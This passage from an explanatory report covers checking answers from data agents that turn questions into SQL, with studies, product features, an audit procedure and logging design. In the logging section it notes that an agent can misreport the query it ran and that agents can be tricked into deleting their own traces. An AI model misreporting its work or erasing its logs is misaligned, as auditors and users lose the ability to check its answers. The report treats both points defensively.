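
Some designs give people more than a single persuasive text to judge. Rai and colleagues, for example, suggest related questions whose answers people can compare. After reading that North has the highest average, the analyst could ask for a list of the customers included and their account types, which would show Dunn's trial account.

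*PleaSQLarify* (2026) describes a system that shows how several possible queries differ. It samples up to 50 queries from a model, groups those with similar results, and asks the user about the SQL feature that would most reduce uncertainty about which query the user means. Suppose there are 50 equally likely queries, each with a different meaning. If 25 exclude trial accounts, the user's answer rules out half the queries, which gains one bit of information. If only one query excludes trial accounts, the expected gain is 0.14 bits, and the system will ask about more informative features first.

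In simulations with a user who always chose correctly, this method often narrowed the candidates to equivalent queries within three to five questions. But it can only offer readings that the model generated, so it would miss an error present in all 50 queries. It would also miss the active filter, because it groups queries by their results on one database. The choices are pieces of SQL, which many users could not read.

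### Experiments that could decide

Ipeirotis and Zheng propose planting wrong queries and measuring how many of them people catch. Planted errors made automatic checkers look better than they were, so using models' real errors would be safer, with experts confirming which answers are wrong. Participants should also see right answers, about as often as a current agent produces them.

An experiment could randomly assign people to see the answer alone, or the answer with a fluent summary, a list of steps, or an editable version of the same list. Everyone would judge the answer and state their confidence before changing anything. People in the first three groups could then request changes by message.

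| Comparison | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Summary and answer only | A lower catch rate with the summary would mean that it increases reliance on wrong answers |
| Steps and summary | A higher catch rate with the steps, at the same false-alarm rate, would mean that inspection helps |
| Editable and fixed steps | More correct final queries, at the same catch rate, would mean that editing helps with repair |

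The researchers could also vary whether the summary is faithful. For half the wrong queries, the summary would describe what the query does, and for the other half it would repeat what the user asked. If people caught the same share of wrong queries in both halves, they would not be using the content of the summary, and making it more faithful would not help them catch more.

They would also need to count the right answers that people make wrong by editing, as with automatic retries. The groups would have to be large, because Ipeirotis and Zheng had ten people in each and could not establish whether an 18-point gap in accuracy was real. Some participants should bring questions about their own data. In most of these experiments, people compared the answer with a written task, but an analyst who asks about "last quarter" has to compare it with what she meant.

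## Reports from deployed systems and how an answer is audited

Companies that run data agents see how the agents handle employees' own questions about the data they work with. Their reports can therefore reveal problems that experiments miss, but the companies choose what to publish.

### Baidu's CoeusBI

*CoeusBI* (Lian, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that thousands of people at the Chinese internet company Baidu use to analyze video, search and advertising data. The language model fills in a form with fields for the measures, the dimensions (the columns to group by), the filters and the time range, and an ordinary program turns the form into SQL. This rules out slips in writing the SQL, but the model can still fill in the form incorrectly.

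Follow-up questions are one source of error. If the agent classifies a question as a follow-up, it edits the previous form instead of starting a new one. In tests on Baidu's data, it correctly identified 98.6% of follow-ups and 98.2% of new questions. When it misclassifies a new question as a follow-up, it keeps using the previous view, a stored query that behaves like a table. If that view has a column with the right name but a different meaning, the query runs and returns the wrong figure.

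To help users notice this, the interface displays the dimensions and measures the agent chose, and users can ask the agent to try again. But if two columns have the same name, users can't tell from the display which one the agent used unless it also identifies the view. A missing trial filter wouldn't show up either, because a filter is neither a dimension nor a measure.

In production, 95.3% of queries ran from start to finish, and experts handled the rest. This figure doesn't measure how many answers were right. Lian and colleagues tested that separately on 171 single questions and 144 questions from longer conversations, and judged 86.5% and 83.3% of the answers useful, respectively. Three database administrators reviewed the answers that differed from the reference result and could accept them by majority vote. Nobody reviewed the answers that matched, so any that matched by coincidence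 counted as useful. The tests also used different language models from the one in production.

In a three-week trial, Lian and colleagues randomly gave 25 of 50 analysts access to CoeusBI. These analysts completed their queries in 55.7% less time on average than those using older tools. The trial didn't measure whether the analysts noticed wrong answers.

### Queries that miss the concept

For *Exploring the Semantic Gap in Agentic Data Systems*, Mahmud and Kandogan (2026) wrote requests about finance, human resources and traffic collisions, and had an agent built on GPT-4o answer the 236 that were feasible. They judged manually that 153 of the queries (65%) ran but computed something other than what the request meant, and they assigned each failure to one of five classes.

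| What went wrong | Share | Request | What the query did |
|---|---|---|---|
| No basis for comparison | 28% | Unusually large withdrawals | Found amounts over 10,000 |
| A process reduced to single records | 26% | Recurring overdrafts | Found any negative balance |
| An official rule replaced by a guess | 19% | Reportable transactions | Found amounts over 50,000 |
| A column used as evidence for the wrong thing | 14% | Most demanding jobs | Ranked job titles by number of records |
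| Wrong calculation | 13% | Highest fatality rate | Ranked by total deaths |

They found similar failures in 19 of 31 financial questions and 88 of 130 difficult questions from BIRD.

These rates probably overstate the problem in current products. GPT-4o is an old model, and the agent had no domain-specific guidance, so it could not have known the official threshold for a reportable transaction. Some of the judgments are also debatable. Mahmud and Kandogan suggest counting a withdrawal as unusually large if it is more than two standard deviations above the average, but that cutoff is a convention too.

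A faithful description, such as "withdrawals over 10,000", would expose many of these failures.

### What users see

Databricks' *Test and monitor a Genie Agent*, Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst Verified Query Repository* and Microsoft's *Creator Improvements in the Data Agent* describe products these companies sell. Baidu and OpenAI built their agents for their own staff.

| Agent | What it shows |
|---|---|
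| Baidu's CoeusBI | The dimensions and measures it chose |
| OpenAI's data agent | A summary of its assumptions and steps, with links to the query results |
| Databricks Genie | Usually prose and a table, sometimes a chart, with the SQL behind a "Show code" button |
| Snowflake Cortex Analyst | The SQL and, in a separate field, any verified query it was based on |
| Microsoft Fabric's data agent | For the people who set it up, the example queries that influenced the final one |

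Databricks acknowledges that non-technical users may not be able to interpret the SQL. OpenAI's summary is easier to read and covers assumptions, which may not be obvious from the SQL alone. However, the agent writes the summary and may describe the query incorrectly.

Some users may not even get the SQL. In the 2025 forum post *Fabric data agent*, Microsoft employee Shiyao reported that when Fabric's agent was called through a second agent, the record of the run contained the question and the answer but no SQL. A support representative replied that Microsoft's software tools did not expose the SQL at the time.

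Access rights can also make an answer misleading. Databricks' *Genie Agents concepts* explains that a question about data the user isn't allowed to see gets an empty response, which the user could take to mean no such records exist. Xu and colleagues describe how OpenAI's agent, when an employee lacks access to a table, either reports this or uses another dataset the employee is allowed to see. Two employees who ask the same question could therefore get answers from different data, so an explanation should name the dataset.

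### "Trusted", "verified" and "certified"

In Genie, the label "Trusted" means that a domain expert supplied the SQL behind the answer. This SQL can be a template in which Genie fills in values such as dates. The expert has checked the template, but Genie still selects the template and values for each question. With a template for revenue by calendar quarter, an analyst could get an answer labeled "Trusted" about the wrong quarter.

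Snowflake's agent looks for a verified query that answers a similar question and uses it to generate new SQL, so the query that runs may differ from the one someone verified. The API reports which verified query the agent used in a field called `confidence`, but this does not give the probability that the answer is right.

"Certified" has a broader meaning. According to Databricks' *Create and manage a Genie Agent*, authorized people can give this mark to a whole agent, so it does not show that anyone has checked a particular answer. Microsoft describes query validation in Fabric as a check that the query is well formed and follows security and responsible AI rules. The query without the trial filter would pass such a check.

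Genie also has an optional feature called Inspect, which runs small queries to check filter values, date ranges and joins, and rewrites the original query if it finds a problem. This could catch a filter on `free trial` when the stored value is `trial`. Databricks' description gives no catch rate or false-alarm rate.

### What the reports cannot show

Microsoft advises against using its Fabric agent where results must be 100% accurate, and Databricks warns that AI models can misunderstand what a user wants. Neither warning includes an error rate.

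The published numbers mostly describe how widely people use the agents. Databricks reports that in 2026 customers created more than 1.5 million Genie Spaces, its name for its agents at the time. Emma Tang, who leads OpenAI's data platform, told VentureBeat that more than 4,000 of the company's 5,000 employees use her team's data tools. Estimating an error rate would require the number of answers and the number of wrong ones. Xu and colleagues continuously test OpenAI's agent against reference queries but do not publish the scores.

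Individual complaints, by contrast, describe errors without showing how common they are. For example, the Fabric customer Raja_Sharma complained in 2025 that the agent did not consistently follow clear instructions in its settings. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compares failures described in research papers with those reported on the software site GitHub. It warns that differences between the two may reflect which failures each source makes visible, not how common they are. Silent failures are probably the most underreported, since a crash is obvious but someone has to recalculate a plausible figure to find that it is wrong.

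Sellers also have a reason to publish successes. OpenAI doesn't sell its data agent, but the account by Xu and colleagues promotes the OpenAI tools used to build it.

A company can get more relevant figures by testing an agent on the company's own questions. Genie accepts up to 500 test questions with reference queries, and a customer can have Genie write those queries. Databricks advises checking them, because otherwise the same misreading could appear in both the answer and the reference. In its standard mode, Genie rates any query that returns no rows as bad unless it exactly matches the reference, so some correct answers are rated as bad.

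### Auditing one answer

An audit can establish whether a particular answer was right and, if not, what went wrong. Suppose the analyst's agent replied in March that South had the highest average revenue per active paying customer, at 250. Its query left out the active filter. Elm, the inactive customer in South, joined in April, and in June a colleague questions the answer. An auditor could proceed as follows:

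1. Recover the question, the earlier conversation and any assumptions the agent made. These include saved memories, which both OpenAI's agent and Genie One, another Databricks assistant, can use in later conversations.
2. Recover the query that actually ran. Some systems repair a query automatically, so it may differ from the one the model first wrote.
3. Identify the version of the data, the version of the model, the user's access rights and the time of the query.
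4. Run the same query again on the March data.
5. Compare the result and the query with each claim in the reply.
6. Ask the analyst what she meant, and check disputed definitions with whoever is responsible for them.

The data version matters because the query now gives a different answer.

| Query | March data | June data |
|---|---|---|
| As the agent ran it | South, 250 | North, 200 |
| With the active filter added | South, 250 | South, 250 |

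An auditor who used the June data would wrongly conclude that the agent had misreported its result. On the March data, the query returns South, 250, so the agent reported the result faithfully. But the reply also said "active", which was wrong because the query has no such filter. Although the answer was right, someone should correct the query before anyone uses it again.

A query's result can also depend on when it is run and who runs it. One of Baidu's reference queries selects "yesterday" relative to the current date, so running it a month later would retrieve a different day's records even from an unchanged copy of the data. In Genie, each user sees only the rows they have permission to see, so an auditor with wider access could get a different total from the same query.

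Zhang points out that a saved answer can depend on rows it does not contain, so checking whether the rows behind it have changed is not enough. Zhang proposes marking saved answers as fresh, possibly stale or undecidable, so that users know when to check them again.

The last step requires a person, because the log does not record whether the analyst meant, for example, calendar or fiscal quarters. The auditor should probably ask her what she meant before showing her the agent's interpretation, since she might accept a plausible one without thinking. The auditor can then run both versions of the query on the March data to see whether the difference affected the answer.

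### Who should write the log

An audit needs records from several parts of the system.

| Record | Who should write it |
|---|---|
| Question, conversation, memories and defaults | The application |
| Model version, prompt and output | The software that calls the model |
| Query that ran, user, access rights and time | The data system |
| Data version, rows returned and total number of rows | The data system |
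| Reply as the user saw it | The application |

The agent should write none of these, because it can misreport what it ran and may not know some facts, such as whether it received every row. It can add its plan, such as an execution contract, to the log, but this should be kept separate from the record of what ran.

Zhang also warns that people can trick agents into deleting their own traces. The log should therefore be append-only (new entries can't replace old ones) and outside the agent's control, and any tampering should be detectable.

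In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested software that records an agent's operations and uses the records to catch errors. They first examined DS-STAR, an existing agent that checks its own work. Of its 580 zero-scoring runs across three benchmarks, 405 (70%) returned a wrong result that looked normal. In one, the agent had to place two top-five lists side by side but paired every item in one list with every item in the other, which gave 25 rows.

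Their own system, RADAR, records the inputs and result of each operation and checks new operations against these records. For example, if it has a complete list of countries containing only "USA" and "Canada", it rejects a filter for "United States" and shows the agent the valid values. If it has seen only part of the list, it allows the filter.

With the same language model, RADAR made 289 silent errors on 1,054 tasks, compared with 405 for DS-STAR. Among delivered answers, RADAR's rate of errors in transforming the data was 3.7%, compared with 12.4% for DS-STAR, but its rate of errors in scope or selection was only slightly lower, at 15.6% compared with 17.6%. A record helps more when a mistake conflicts with the data than when the agent makes a valid selection that the user did not intend. RADAR also uses a better method of finding relevant data, so the records do not account for all the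 improvement.

Genie keeps some of the records an audit needs. Its query history shows who ran each query, but people who manage an agent can permanently delete conversations. These managers can see the questions in a private conversation but not the full exchange or results. Detailed results from a company's tests of Genie disappear after a week, although the SQL remains. Databricks' *AI/BI and Genie One release notes 2026* (2026) describes a test feature, introduced on November 5, that exports traces from Genie One and Databricks' coding assistant. An administrator has to turn the feature on, so traces may be missing for answers given before then.

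Keeping every record can also conflict with privacy law. Zhang suggests that when a company must delete data, it should record the deletion. A later auditor would then know that they can no longer verify the answer, instead of mistaking the missing data for an error.

### Why re-running the model is no substitute

Asking the agent the same question again produces a new answer, which may come from a different query. Zhang cites a test in which one prompt, run 1,000 times, produced 80 different outputs even with random word choice turned off. The model may also have changed since the first answer. On October 15, 2026, Databricks upgraded the models behind Genie's multi-step Agent mode without changing the product's name. New memories, examples or table descriptions can also affect the answer.

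In Genie, the "Refresh data" button runs the saved query again, while "Regenerate response" asks the model for a new answer. Neither recreates the March answer by itself, because refreshing uses the current data and regenerating may also change the query.

An agent that gives the same answer again may have used a different query. On the March data, an agent that now includes the active filter would still answer South, 250, which would hide the mistake by appearing to confirm the old answer.

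Zhang recommends treating the model's logged output as a fixed input and replaying only the data system's work. Running the model again can still help the company decide whether to change the agent's instructions. For example, the company can ask the question 100 times to estimate how often the current agent leaves out the filter.
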